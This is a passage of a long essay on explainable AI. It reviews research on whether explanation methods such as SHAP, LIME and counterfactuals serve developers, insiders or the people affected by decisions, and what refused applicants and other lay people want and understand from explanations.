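Developers are again the most common audience, but by a small margin. Twenty-one respondents named them, 17 named experts in other fields and ten named non-experts. The last figure is the highest in any of these studies for people without training, though these non-experts may not be the people the model makes decisions about. The intended audience may also never see the explanation. Twenty-four of the 34 respondents worked at universities and only six in industry, so many of the projects may never have affected anyone, which could also explain why only three respondents mentioned regulations.

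Another nine respondents had used only interpretable models. Seven of them included experts in other fields among their intended audiences, and one included non-experts. The sample is tiny, but it provides no evidence that developers choose interpretable models for the sake of the people affected by them.

Developers of language systems described their motives differently. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen practitioners and researchers for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*. Thirteen gave reasons related to justifying the system's output, such as winning users' trust or complying with regulations. Debugging was also a common reason. One data scientist said that clients such as doctors and patients feared models that gave no reasons, and that explanations would reassure them. These answers suggest that developers don't want explanations only for themselves.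 But they describe the developers' goals, and the study does not record how many patients received an explanation. Eleven of the fifteen considered their present methods insufficient for their goals.

In some organisations, even the engineers don't use these methods. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed fifteen engineers and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *Los Angeles Times*, about the software that recommends articles. Nobody said that their organisation used an explainability algorithm for any purpose, though one product manager guessed that the engineers "probably use everything". To find out why a recommendation had gone wrong, engineers typically picked a few readers and checked their recommendations by hand.

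Three of the nine organisations had built dashboards for their newsrooms. At one, staff could show an editor why the model had ranked an article lower than the editor expected, for example because it had not attracted young readers. Editors, who are closer to operators than to developers, therefore received something like an explanation. Readers got very little. One participant's organisation attached general labels to some recommendations, such as "based in the area", and four participants were open to explaining more in future. Lenders may have better reasons than newspapers to explain their decisions, because showing a reader the wrong article does far less harm than refusing an applicant a loan.

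### Do the developers benefit?

People who receive an explanation may not be able to use it. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) describes three online surveys about software with AI built in. In the first, 212 people rated how much they wanted explanations of various programs. Those with little interest in technology wanted them equally for AI and for ordinary software such as email. Technically experienced people wanted fewer explanations of ordinary software, but about as many as everyone else when the software used AI. In the second, seventeen computer science students and professionals looked at examples of LIME and SHAP and were about evenly split on whether they were helpful.

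For the third survey, Weber planted faults in a dataset of Californian house prices. He replaced the income figure in a quarter of the records whose house value was above 200,000, and swapped the labels for longitude and number of households. Twenty-one people then used LIME and SHAP to check whether the system was working properly. Two found a fault using SHAP, and one found a fault using LIME. Even so, participants generally had a good impression of both methods and felt they understood the model.

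Fourteen of the 21 participants were students, and Weber notes that neither method was designed for debugging. The result still weakens the evidence from surveys in which developers report that explanations help them. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped significantly or moderately, but eight had not checked whether the explanations were correct. Five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations.

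### Explanations that do reach affected people

People who are refused credit in the United States routinely receive explanations, because the law entitles them to the main reasons for the refusal. A typical letter lists up to four short phrases, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which appears on the government's sample form. A lender with a complex model may use SHAP to choose the phrases. The applicant then receives a feature attribution, but without its numbers or reference group.

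Users of Facebook and some other platforms can click on an advertisement to find out why they saw it. The explanation usually lists some of the advertiser's criteria, such as an age range or a country, and perhaps an interest that the platform has inferred. However, millions of people may meet the same criteria, and the list explains little about how the platform's own model selects which of them see the advertisement.

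People whose posts a platform removes commonly learn which rule they broke, and European law also requires platforms to tell them whether software was involved. Moderators may receive more detail. For example, the credit firm described by Bhatt and colleagues also flags malicious reviews, and it can highlight for the moderator the word that contributed most to the flag. The person who wrote the review could use that word to argue that the software had wrongly flagged a joke, which would be much harder to do with only the name of the rule.

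These examples show that who receives explanations depends on what one counts. A lender that refuses 50,000 people a year may send 50,000 lists of reasons, probably far more explanations than its engineers read. If each use of a method counts once, as in the table of eight, all those lists count as one use, the same as one engineer's heatmaps. Developers may therefore account for most uses of explanation methods, while affected people receive more explanations, most of them only a few words long.

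### Developers or insiders?

Research since 2020 better supports the broad claim that organisations keep detailed explanations mostly for insiders than the narrower claim that developers receive the most. Editors receive the dashboards at news organisations, and clinicians, not patients, receive the chart of features in the intensive care system. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, report that financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values into prose for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers. Some of these staff talk to customers every day, so a fuller explanation may now get as far as the employee who speaks to an applicant on the phone.

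Evite and colleagues count the public among the three main groups who receive or rely on explanations in finance, but their twenty interviews, in 2025, were with executives, developers, regulators and other professionals. The interviewees regarded accuracy and legal compliance as essential, and thought ease of understanding determines whether people trust and use a system. Studies of practice since 2020 have asked professionals whom they explain things to, but none has asked refused applicants what explanation they received. No study has counted recipients across a whole industry either, so it is unknown whether developers still receive explanations more often than other groups, or by how much.

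## Why has the work served developers before affected people?

Developers can benefit from explanations that are often wrong, because they can test them quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer uses SHAP charts to spot suspicious features, and that one suspicion in five turns out to be a real fault in the model. She can check each suspicion within ten minutes by changing the feature and rerunning the model, so she finds a fault about every fifty minutes on average and loses only time on the false leads. A loan applicant who gets equally unreliable advice, such as to save another €10,000, may need two years to follow it before learning whether it was right. At the same success rate, the applicant would need ten years on average to find advice that works.

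The methods can therefore be useful to developers even if they work poorly, as Weber's test with planted faults suggests they do, as long as their failures do little harm. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations valued explanations for helping engineers notice where a model departed from their own intuition or that of experts. When that happens, either the model has learned an accidental pattern in the data or the explanation is misleading, and engineers can often find out which with further runs. An applicant who reads something odd in her letter can't run the model to check.

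Researchers can also measure a developer's benefit more easily. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, summarises an argument that she made with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. They propose that anyone who invents an explanation method should name a task and show that people do it better with the explanation. In a randomised experiment, the value of the explanation is

$$V = \mathbb{E}[\text{score with explanation}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score without explanation}]$$

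where the score measures how well a person's decision turned out. For a developer, it could be the accuracy of the repaired model, which she can calculate the same afternoon. One of Hullman's other examples is a rejected loan applicant who must decide whether to put effort into changing some part of her application. Her score would depend on whether the next application succeeds and on what the effort cost her, so researchers might have to follow refused applicants for years. Hullman thinks that many papers on explainable AI, and perhaps most, do not clearly specify a task at all.

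### What researchers test

About three-quarters of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined proposed a new method, and researchers can publish a method without meeting anybody who would receive its explanations. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count how many papers included a human evaluation. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large research database, of which 253 had phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253. Sixteen were off topic, 109 had no human evaluation and 128 had one, which is 0.7 per cent of the 18,254.

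That figure is almost certainly too low. It assumes that none of the other 18,001 papers included a human study, but the researchers did not read them. Their search would have missed any study described only in the main text. It would also have missed an abstract that mentioned a "user study" but used none of the listed phrases, because "study" was not a search term. Other reviewers have found many more studies. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, and *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) counted 220 published between January 2012 and July 2022. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search was imprecise, but calculate that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 per cent.

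Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11 per cent of papers, partly because their language model could find studies that an abstract leaves out, and partly because they looked only at leading machine learning conferences. Suh and colleagues searched a database that covers many other fields. Some of its papers use explanation methods for scientific discovery, where a test on the public would have little point, though Suh and colleagues believe that such papers are a small minority. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which evaluated explanations with users. The share at leading conferences is therefore probably between a tenth and a fifth, but nobody has a reliable figure for the wider literature.

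Many of the human studies are poor tests of whether an explanation works. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report the number of participants. Many used college students, even for tools meant for pilots or doctors, and some had only two or three experts. Participants often had to say whether they thought something was explainable, or to choose between the new method and an obviously worse one. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers lacked features such as a comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation, and that the participants and settings did not closely resemble real users and settings. A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but no content, such as "we refused your application because of the result of our assessment". If people trust the decision just as much after reading a placebo, the content of the real explanation did not increase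 their trust.

Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, had warned of this years earlier. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) borrowed an argument from the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers who make the design decisions and so design for themselves. They wrote that most AI researchers were building explanations "for ourselves, rather than for the intended users". As a rough check, they looked at the reading list for a workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers that were on topic, only four drew on social science research about explanation, and only one built its method on that research. Four evaluated their explanations using data on human behaviour.

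Research on how people explain things to each other, which Miller and colleagues wanted other researchers to read, shows that people who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. "Because he was hot" explains why Mr Jones opened the window, but it doesn't help someone who wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. Similarly, a refused applicant may want to know why the bank turned her down this year when it approved her last year. SHAP compares her with the average of a reference group that someone else chose. A developer who finds that comparison unhelpful can choose another group.

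These counts don't prove that academic incentives are to blame. That would require evidence on how conferences and employers treat the two kinds of work. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slower and more expensive, and ask reviewers to treat good evaluation as a contribution in itself. But reviewers cannot be the whole problem. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls that a 2023 workshop he helped organise specifically for practical applications of explainable AI received fewer papers on applications than the organisers expected. The problem is also not unique to explainable AI. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that after Suh and colleagues presented their results, researchers in medicine and in privacy and security told them that their own fields had the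 same problem. A researcher in disability studies described developers who tested tools for blind people on sighted people in blindfolds.

### Whom DARPA meant by "end user"

A shortage of human studies is only part of the problem, because researchers can test explanations on thousands of people without including anyone whom a decision affects. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a large programme that shows this. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), promised methods that would help "end users" understand and appropriately trust AI systems. The agency expected to fund about eight to twelve teams to build these systems, at $800,000 to $2 million each per year, or between $26 million and $96 million in total over the planned four years.

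DARPA defined the end user as someone who depends on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions. That could describe a loan applicant, but DARPA meant an operator. Its examples were an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity to investigate and a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous system on future missions. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes the user as "a domain expert, but not a machine learning or AI expert" and says that explanations do not need to be tailored to the user's expertise.

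In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later set of slides, Matt Turek of DARPA divides users into developers, "end users/service members", and policymakers or regulators. The fields he lists include law, finance and medicine, but he includes no group for defendants, borrowers or patients. Turek reports that the programme's user studies had 12,700 participants, 10,800 of whom took part unsupervised, for example on a website that pays people for small online tasks.

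Two of the main findings were that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and that they improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need help. Both matter most to someone who can overrule the system, such as an analyst. A refused applicant may be certain that the system is wrong and still be unable to change its decision.

DARPA had good reason to study the people who would use its systems, and it funded only part of the field. It plausibly influenced what other researchers meant by "end user", but this is unproven. Even meetings about explaining systems to people outside an organisation may not include those whom decisions affect. For example, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a day-long workshop for academics, industry experts, legal scholars and policymakers.

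### What happens when developers write for patients

An organisation that wants to explain a model to the people it affects will probably give the job to its developers, because few projects have access to a specialist in explaining AI to lay people. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested how well developers do this job and whether written rules help. Their 194 participants were students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, but 63 per cent had some experience as data scientists and 29 per cent had worked in industry.

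The students had to explain a hypothetical low-cost device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a diabetic eye disease that can lead to blindness. The device uses a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender to grade the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Nurses or trained volunteers would use it in mobile clinics or patients' homes. Each student received a working model and wrote two sets of pages, one about the device in general and one about a single diagnosis. The assignment took about eight hours, after four hours of lectures and lab work on explanation methods and transparency.

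In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of a policy. Three versions consisted of a single sentence from an American government document, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. That sentence called for plain-language documentation, notice of who is responsible for the system, and clear explanations of outcomes. The other three versions added a detailed list of requirements. The policy's stated purpose was either to preserve people's dignity or to help people work effectively with the AI, and some versions gave no purpose. The students assessed their own compliance, and it did not affect their grades.

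The wording of the requirements made almost no difference. Students usually reported the model's accuracy whether or not their version required it, and they rarely named the responsible organisation, although every version required that. Of the explanations of a single diagnosis, 98 per cent included an eye image with highlighted pixels or boxes, usually made with ready-made software for anchors, LIME or SHAP. Many students said they had complied when they plainly had not.

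In the second experiment, all 70 students received the detailed policy, and their grades depended on following it. The researchers also told them to write the general pages for nurses and the diagnosis for patients. Compliance rose on almost every requirement, but only 20 per cent of students stated which personal data the device had used, and only 47 per cent explained how to report misuse or harm. Some encouraged readers to report problems but gave no contact details.

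Better compliance did little for readers. Nahar and colleagues identified four common problems, and many solutions had more than one.

| Problem | Example | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Even an expert could not interpret it, or it was technically wrong | A list of SHAP values for only the top row of pixels in the image | 7% of explanations for patients, 12% of those for nurses |
| The reader would need to know machine learning | A highlighted eye image with no description of what the highlighting means | 88% of all solutions |
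| The patient would need medical training | The word "microaneurysms" with no definition | 22% of explanations for patients |
| It ignored how people would use the device | A diagnosis with no advice on what to do next | 66% of participants |

Grading made a statistically significant difference only to the last problem, mainly in the pages for nurses. The policy required students to cover topics such as limitations and how to report harm, so even those who only wanted to meet the requirements had to think about something other than the model.

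The detailed policy also required language at an eighth-grade reading level, suitable for a 13- or 14-year-old. Only four of the explanations for patients met this standard, and no student met it in both sets of pages. The researchers used the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school year a reader needs to have reached:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

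The reading test is harsh on medical writing. One student's explanation, which Nahar and colleagues single out as suitable for patients, begins, "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition." That sentence has 10 words and 25 syllables and scores about grade 18, mostly because of the name of the disease. The next two sentences describe the danger to the patient's sight and urge a prompt visit to a specialist. The three together score about grade 11. An explanation can therefore fail the reading test and still give a patient the information she needs. The 88 per cent that required knowledge of machine learning are stronger evidence of failure.

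In their written reflections, almost all the students said they found it hard to write clearly. One argued that engineers should spend their time on systems instead of documentation. Hardly any mentioned how hard it is to know what a patient or nurse would want explained, which Nahar and colleagues regard as the root of the problem. Even the better explanations included more than the clinicians they had consulted wanted, such as instructions for reading the highlighted image.

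The experiments have clear limits. The participants were doing homework, with no designers to help them and no patients or nurses to ask, whereas a company that makes medical devices might have all of these. The researchers judged for themselves what patients and nurses would understand, without asking any to read the explanations. They changed both the grading and the named readers in the second experiment, and ran it with a different class, so they cannot be sure how much of the improvement came from grading. But the students had recently studied explanation methods, which many working developers have not, so the results are still good evidence against expecting a useful letter from an untrained developer who is given a policy.

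### Why an organisation may keep an explanation to itself

Some organisations withhold the explanations they have, and the best-documented reason is that the explanations look wrong. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally judge explanations against expert opinion, and that the methods often produce explanations that conflict with it. Some organisations therefore have an expert check each explanation before anyone else sees it. The mismatch arises partly because models learn coincidences in the data. When an explanation looks wrong for this reason, withholding it may deprive the applicant of their best evidence for a complaint.

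The same interviews revealed technical obstacles. Some explanations take too long to compute while a customer waits, as the insurer found with influence functions. Slow computation can't explain much of why lenders explain so little to the people they refuse, since a lender that takes days to send a letter has time for a few minutes of computing. Realistic counterfactuals are also hard to find, and lenders have good reason not to send advice that nobody could follow.

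Bhatt and colleagues also report a concern about privacy. Outsiders can sometimes use what a model reveals to reconstruct information about the people in its training data, which researchers call model inversion. The risk depends on the kind of explanation. An insurer that shows a customer the records of similar drivers may expose those drivers, but telling an applicant that her debts are too high reveals much less about anyone else.

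Other reasons rest more on argument than on observation. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) lists trade secrets, security and gaming among the concerns that may make organisations reluctant to explain. Gaming is a serious worry only for some features. If a lender revealed that it deducts points for applications made after midnight, people would apply during the day without becoming more likely to repay. If it revealed that it counts existing debt against applicants, some would pay off their debts, which might well make them safer borrowers.

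Legal risk may be another reason. A lender that tells applicants exactly how its model used their postcodes may be giving them evidence for a discrimination claim. Bhatt and colleagues mention neither lawsuits nor trade secrets when summarising why organisations did not show explanations to affected people. This does not rule out either reason, since a company that kept quiet for fear of being sued would be unlikely to admit it to an interviewer.

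### Could serving developers first be the right order?

Affected people can benefit from explanations that they never see. If a fault causes a model to wrongly refuse one applicant in a hundred, a developer who uses an explanation to find and repair it before launch spares 500 of the next 50,000 applicants a wrongful refusal. None of them has to read and understand a letter or complain. Explanation methods can also improve a model directly. Turek describes a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, that compares the parts of an image that led to a classification with the evidence the model relied on in training, and corrects the classification if they do not match. The technique raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on pictures of birds, and by 1.4 percentage points on both dogs and aircraft.

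These gains depend on developers looking for the faults that harm applicants. A developer who wants better predictions may never check whether the lender's threshold is fair. She also usually cannot tell that an applicant's income is recorded incorrectly, which the applicant could spot.

Outside testing could protect people in ways that individual explanations cannot. Suppose a lender refuses 30 per cent of applicants from one district and 20 per cent of equally creditworthy applicants from another. Every refusal letter might give a plausible reason, such as low income or a short credit history, and no single applicant could detect the difference. An auditor with access to all the decisions could find it quickly. Some affected people seem to prefer this kind of protection. Drawing on their own and others' research, Nahar and colleagues report that end users tend not to want detailed technical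 explanations, and care more about whether a model was involved, which data it used and whether a third party had audited it.

But an auditor needs access, which a lender may refuse unless the law requires it. Even a thorough audit might show only that the model is right about 95 per cent of applicants. A person in the other 5 per cent would still need a way to find out that the decision about her was wrong.

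## What do affected people want to know, and what do they understand?

If a bank turns down an applicant and she suspects a mistake, she will probably start by asking why. Whether the answer helps depends on what she wanted to know and how she understands the reply.

### What people count as an explanation

Psychologists and philosophers studied how people explain things to each other long before LIME and SHAP existed. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on the subject and identifies four findings that Miller thought most AI researchers did not know.

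People who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. They also seem to judge causes by imagining what would have happened without them. Miller describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues in which participants watched two balls collide and had to work out what would have happened without the collision. Eye tracking showed that they looked along the path the ball would have taken.

Another finding is that people want to hear only one or two causes of an event, although any event has an enormous number. For example, a bank would not have refused an applicant if it had never opened a branch in her town, but nobody would accept that as the reason. People are good at picking the causes that matter to the listener, but Miller warns that biases influence what they pick.

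People also find statistics unsatisfying as reasons unless someone can explain what causes the pattern. In the points card example, perhaps nobody could explain what causes the pattern behind the penalty for applications made after midnight.

Finally, people explain things in conversation. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. A user asks why it called one animal a spider instead of a beetle, and the program replies that the animal has eight legs while beetles have six. The user then asks how it counted the legs, how it knows that spiders have eight, and why the animal could not be an octopus. Each question depends on the previous answer, so someone explaining a decision by letter would have to guess them all in advance.

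Of the four common methods, counterfactual explanations fit this account best, since they contrast two outcomes and usually mention only a few features. But they compare a loan applicant with a slightly different version of herself, and she may want to know why her brother got a loan when she didn't. SHAP gives every feature a number, so somebody still has to choose which features to mention.

Miller's review covers which explanations people find natural and satisfying, but a satisfying explanation can be false. Most of the research he reviews concerns everyday explanations between people. Miller thinks the findings carry over to AI, partly because people attribute human-like traits to artificial systems, but the only way to find out what affected people want from a bank or a public agency is to ask them.

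### Questions before a decision

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI and let them ask the questions themselves. Half considered an algorithm that the Austrian employment service had developed to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. Counsellors would have used the scores to decide what support to offer, but the service put the system on hold in 2021 without ever using it. Six of these twelve participants were counsellors, and the other six were current or former job-seekers. The remaining twelve, mostly retired, considered a wristband that raises an alarm when an elderly wearer falls and records sleep, movement and eating.

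Each participant questioned a researcher about the system for 30 minutes, then had to vote on whether to adopt it. For the last 15 minutes of questioning, they also had a list of typical questions from AI developers and designers.

| Subject of the question | Example, paraphrased | Times asked |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which facts about me does it consider, and how much does each count? | 31 |
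| Errors, limits and reliability | What mistakes is it likely to make? | 51 |
| Data | Where do the data come from, and are they safe? | 43 |
| Purpose | What does society gain from this? | 18 |
| Whether using it is right | Can anyone sort people by a few variables? | 9 |
| Responsibility | Who decided on this, and who runs it? | 4 |
| Place in the organisation | Who sees the data, and how can someone correct a result? | 28 |

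These are not all the questions, and the totals exaggerate people's interest in the technology. Participants asked most of the questions about data, and many about the system itself, only after they had the list, and they read some of them out word for word. They asked most of the questions about features before they had the list. Of the 31 questions about features, 28 concerned the employment algorithm. Without prompting from a developer, people wanted to know what would count for or against a job-seeker.

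People's questions also depended on how dangerous the system seemed. Those who saw high risks tended to ask what the organisation intended by it, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked in practice, including whether they could wear the wristband in the shower. One job-seeker wanted to see any analysis of themselves and asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" Eleven of the twelve people who considered the wristband voted to adopt it, compared with five of the eleven who voted on the employment algorithm.

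None of these people had received a decision from either system. They were judging a policy, so unsurprisingly they asked only six questions in all about what the system would do with a specific case.

### Questions after a decision

People emphasize different things when they imagine that a decision has already gone against them. For the doctoral thesis *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Delft University of Technology, 2025), Yurrita Semperena interviewed 21 people in six countries who rented out their homes to short-term visitors. The interviews concerned an algorithm that the city of Amsterdam had designed, but not put into use, to help inspectors decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate.

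Each participant received a mock letter with their own name and address. It accused them of renting out their home illegally, warned that they could be fined up to €21,750, and mentioned that the city used AI to detect such cases. The decision was imaginary, but the participants did rent out property in cities that look for illegal rentals, so they could plausibly have received a real letter like it.

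All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. They needed the reason to work out what had happened. They might have broken a rule without knowing it, the city might have overlooked their licence, or they might not have rented out the home at all. If they had broken the rule and saw the evidence, they would accept the warning. Many also asked for the policy so they could compare it with what they had done.

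Participants then saw an information sheet with a mock SHAP explanation. It listed the features that had raised the risk score, starting with "street code +3.87" and whether the person who reported the rental was anonymous, at +2.5. The explanation did not satisfy them. One participant said "Don't give me these numbers," complained that a probability could rest on a thousand things, and asked for the concrete reason.

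A better chart would not resolve that complaint. The street code may have raised the score, but living in a particular street is not an offence. The participant wanted the grounds for the accusation, such as an advertisement placed without a licence on a particular date. The model did not contain those grounds, because it only estimated which reports deserved a closer look.

Interest in the model itself depended on what people knew about AI. Yurrita Semperena recruited seven people with low knowledge of AI, seven with medium and seven with high. Those with low knowledge mostly did not want to know how the model worked, because they could not see how the information would help them object. Those with medium knowledge also wanted to know about the data, which they could use to raise questions of privacy and bias. Only the two participants who had experience with AI fairness generally expected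 to use details of the model and its development. Several others suggested that an independent expert could examine such details for them.

Affected people also commonly ask how they could improve the decision. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) reports this question from interviews with ten people who had used online services that make decisions about credit cards or insurance. They also generally wanted more transparency. Their question differs from those in the rental case because someone refused a credit card can apply again, while someone accused of breaking the law mainly wants to clear their name.

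### "Is this a good reason?"

An applicant may understand which rule the bank applied and still object to it. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) examined how people judge such rules. Nineteen people in a British city each read fifteen fictional cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, frozen a bank account, or chosen a passenger to leave an overbooked flight. Most cases came with one of four kinds of explanation, and the participants thought aloud as they read.

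Two of the four kinds of explanation resembled feature attributions and counterfactuals. A third described a similar past case. For example, Sarah, who had been driving for 17 years, learned that she did not qualify for the cheapest insurance because a similar customer, Claire, had had an accident. The fourth gave statistics for people of the same age, sex or occupation.

Many participants objected in principle to judging one person by others. The paper's title comes from one of them. Another pointed out that a colleague's poor performance after promotion did not mean the next candidate would perform badly too. This objection applies to almost every machine learning system, and telling the participant more about Claire would not answer it.

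Others were comfortable with statistical predictions, or thought that fairness was the wrong standard for a computer. Participants were more willing to accept a refusal if it followed from something the person had done, or if the explanation offered a realistic alternative, such as borrowing less. They rejected reasons that nobody could do anything about. One participant said that a figure for the share of women whose accounts the bank had frozen "gives you nothing".

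*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) bases a proposal on this distinction. A descriptive explanation covers how the system reached a result, while a justification covers why deciding that way is acceptable. Kolářová and Schmude drafted two examples for the Austrian employment algorithm. One sets out arguments for and against the claim that wrong classifications could harm job-seekers, and the other lists the ethical principles the employment service said it had followed.

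The second example shows the weakness of the idea, which is that an organisation can list admirable principles without following them. The position paper suggests a further sheet on whether the organisation does follow them. It also says justifications should help people accept some decisions and challenge others. That is reasonable, but the paper has no experiment to support it, and a bank would have an interest in writing justifications that lead people to accept its decisions.

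Together these studies suggest that an applicant might need five different things from the bank:

| Her question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| How did my income affect the result? | An explanation of the model |
| What did you have on file about me? | A copy of the data used |
| Why should that count against anyone? | A justification of the rule |
| Who made this decision? | The name of a responsible person or department |
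| What can I do if it is wrong? | Instructions for an appeal |

LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and anchors all address the question in the first row. An office worker could answer the second, fourth and fifth questions without any explanation method. If the bank adopted the rule only because it predicted well, the office worker and the data scientist might both be unable to answer the third.

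### What people understand when somebody checks

Finding out what people have learned is harder than asking them what they want. One way to test their understanding is to ask what the system would decide in a new case and check their answers, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) describes similar tasks for the Austrian employment algorithm. Participants read a text, held a dialogue or used an interactive display, then predicted job-seekers' employability and explained the algorithm in their own words.

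The results of such tests are mixed. Schmude and colleagues summarise an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2019) with a university admissions algorithm. Lay participants understood the algorithm better when the explanation showed its inner workings, and also when they could interact with the explanation. This supports the idea that people learn about a system by trying things out, as a developer does. But Bove and colleagues later found the opposite effect when they tested interactive explanations of car insurance prices, and suggested that the difference in subject matter might be the reason. If so, a format that works for university applicants may confuse drivers, and designers would need to run their own test before relying on either result.

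Schmude and colleagues also describe a study in which SHAP fared no better. Bertrand and colleagues interviewed experts and customers about a program that gives automated financial advice, designed explanations based on what they learned, and tested them in a large survey. Explanations based on SHAP did not improve people's understanding or help them judge how far to trust the advice. The researchers had designed the explanations around what people had asked for, so ignoring the audience cannot be the whole reason for the failure.

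The evidence is a little better for counterfactual explanations that give ranges of values. In a study of 252 online participants, VanNostrand and colleagues (2024) compared giving a single set of values that would have changed the decision with giving ranges. People who saw ranges answered more questions about the system correctly, felt they understood it better and were more confident in their answers.

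A likely reason is that with a single counterfactual, readers have to guess the outcome at any other value, while a range gives the outcome for every value inside it. But ranges did not help people predict the model's output in the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues.

These experiments, like those with short and long apartment-price formulas, suggest that lay people can learn how a system behaves if the explanation gives them the answer almost directly. They do much worse when they have to work it out from a list of contributions. All the experiments used decisions that the researchers had set up. A real applicant would have a stronger motive to read carefully, but she would also be upset and, unlike the participants, would not be paid to finish.

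### Feeling that you understand

Researchers often ask people to rate their own understanding instead of testing it, but the two methods measure different things. Schmude and colleagues asked their 24 participants for a rating before and after the interview. Before they had received any answers to their questions, only four said they did not understand the system well. When asked to explain a high rating, an 80-year-old participant mentioned television programmes about AI. Others talked about the job market or digitisation in general.

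After half an hour of answers, most participants rated their understanding the same as before, four rated it higher and six rated it lower. "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it," said one job-seeker. That participant had probably learned something. A good explanation can correct people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Schmude and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues had also found, using a proper test, that people could know more about an algorithm while feeling that they knew less.

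A bank that asked its customers whether its letters were clear could therefore mistake an improvement for a failure. It could also make the opposite mistake. Nine of the 24 participants became more confident in their vote, and this had little to do with whether they felt they understood the system better. Some could tell that they were missing something but could not say what. Others wanted to hand the problem to someone they trusted, such as their family or job centre staff, and one asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?"

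Relying on someone else is often sensible, as when most people trust a pharmacist to understand their medicines for them. But unlike the researcher, who had no stake in the employment algorithm, an adviser may have an interest in the decision. A loan applicant's nearest source of advice, for example, may be the bank that has just refused her.

People can also report that they understand a decision process that does not exist. This problem with self-ratings is clearest in the online studies by Binns and colleagues, where participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understand the process by which the decision was made". The researchers had written the explanations themselves instead of generating them from a real model, so no rating could be right or wrong. Yet participants who felt they understood a decision were more likely to call the process fair (a correlation of 0.40) and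 the outcome deserved (0.36). These correlations do not show which feeling came first. Someone who already agrees with a refusal may see no need to look for a gap in the reasoning.

### Explanations with nothing in them

If an empty explanation can make people feel they understand, it might work almost as well as a real one. In the best-known test of this, in 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone approach people at a photocopier and ask to go first. When the stranger had five pages and gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When the stranger claimed to be in a rush, 94 per cent did. But 93 per cent also agreed when the stranger said, "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new.

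Eiband and colleagues (2019) studied a program that recommends food, giving 30 participants real explanations, empty ones or none. Empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones, but the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

In a less often mentioned part of Langer's experiment, the stranger had twenty pages to copy, and the empty reason stopped working. Only 24 per cent agreed, the same as with no reason, compared with 42 per cent for the real one. People considered the reason more carefully when the favour was a bigger inconvenience. This gives some hope that an applicant who badly needs a loan might notice that a letter gave her no real reason. But "because I have to make copies" is easy to recognise as empty if one thinks about it. "Your score was affected by several factors in your financial profile" sounds more informative, and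 a person who does not know how the model works has less to compare it with.

### Trust and the wish to appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin measured how explanations affect people's wish to appeal by asking 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the average answers on scales from one to seven.

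| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
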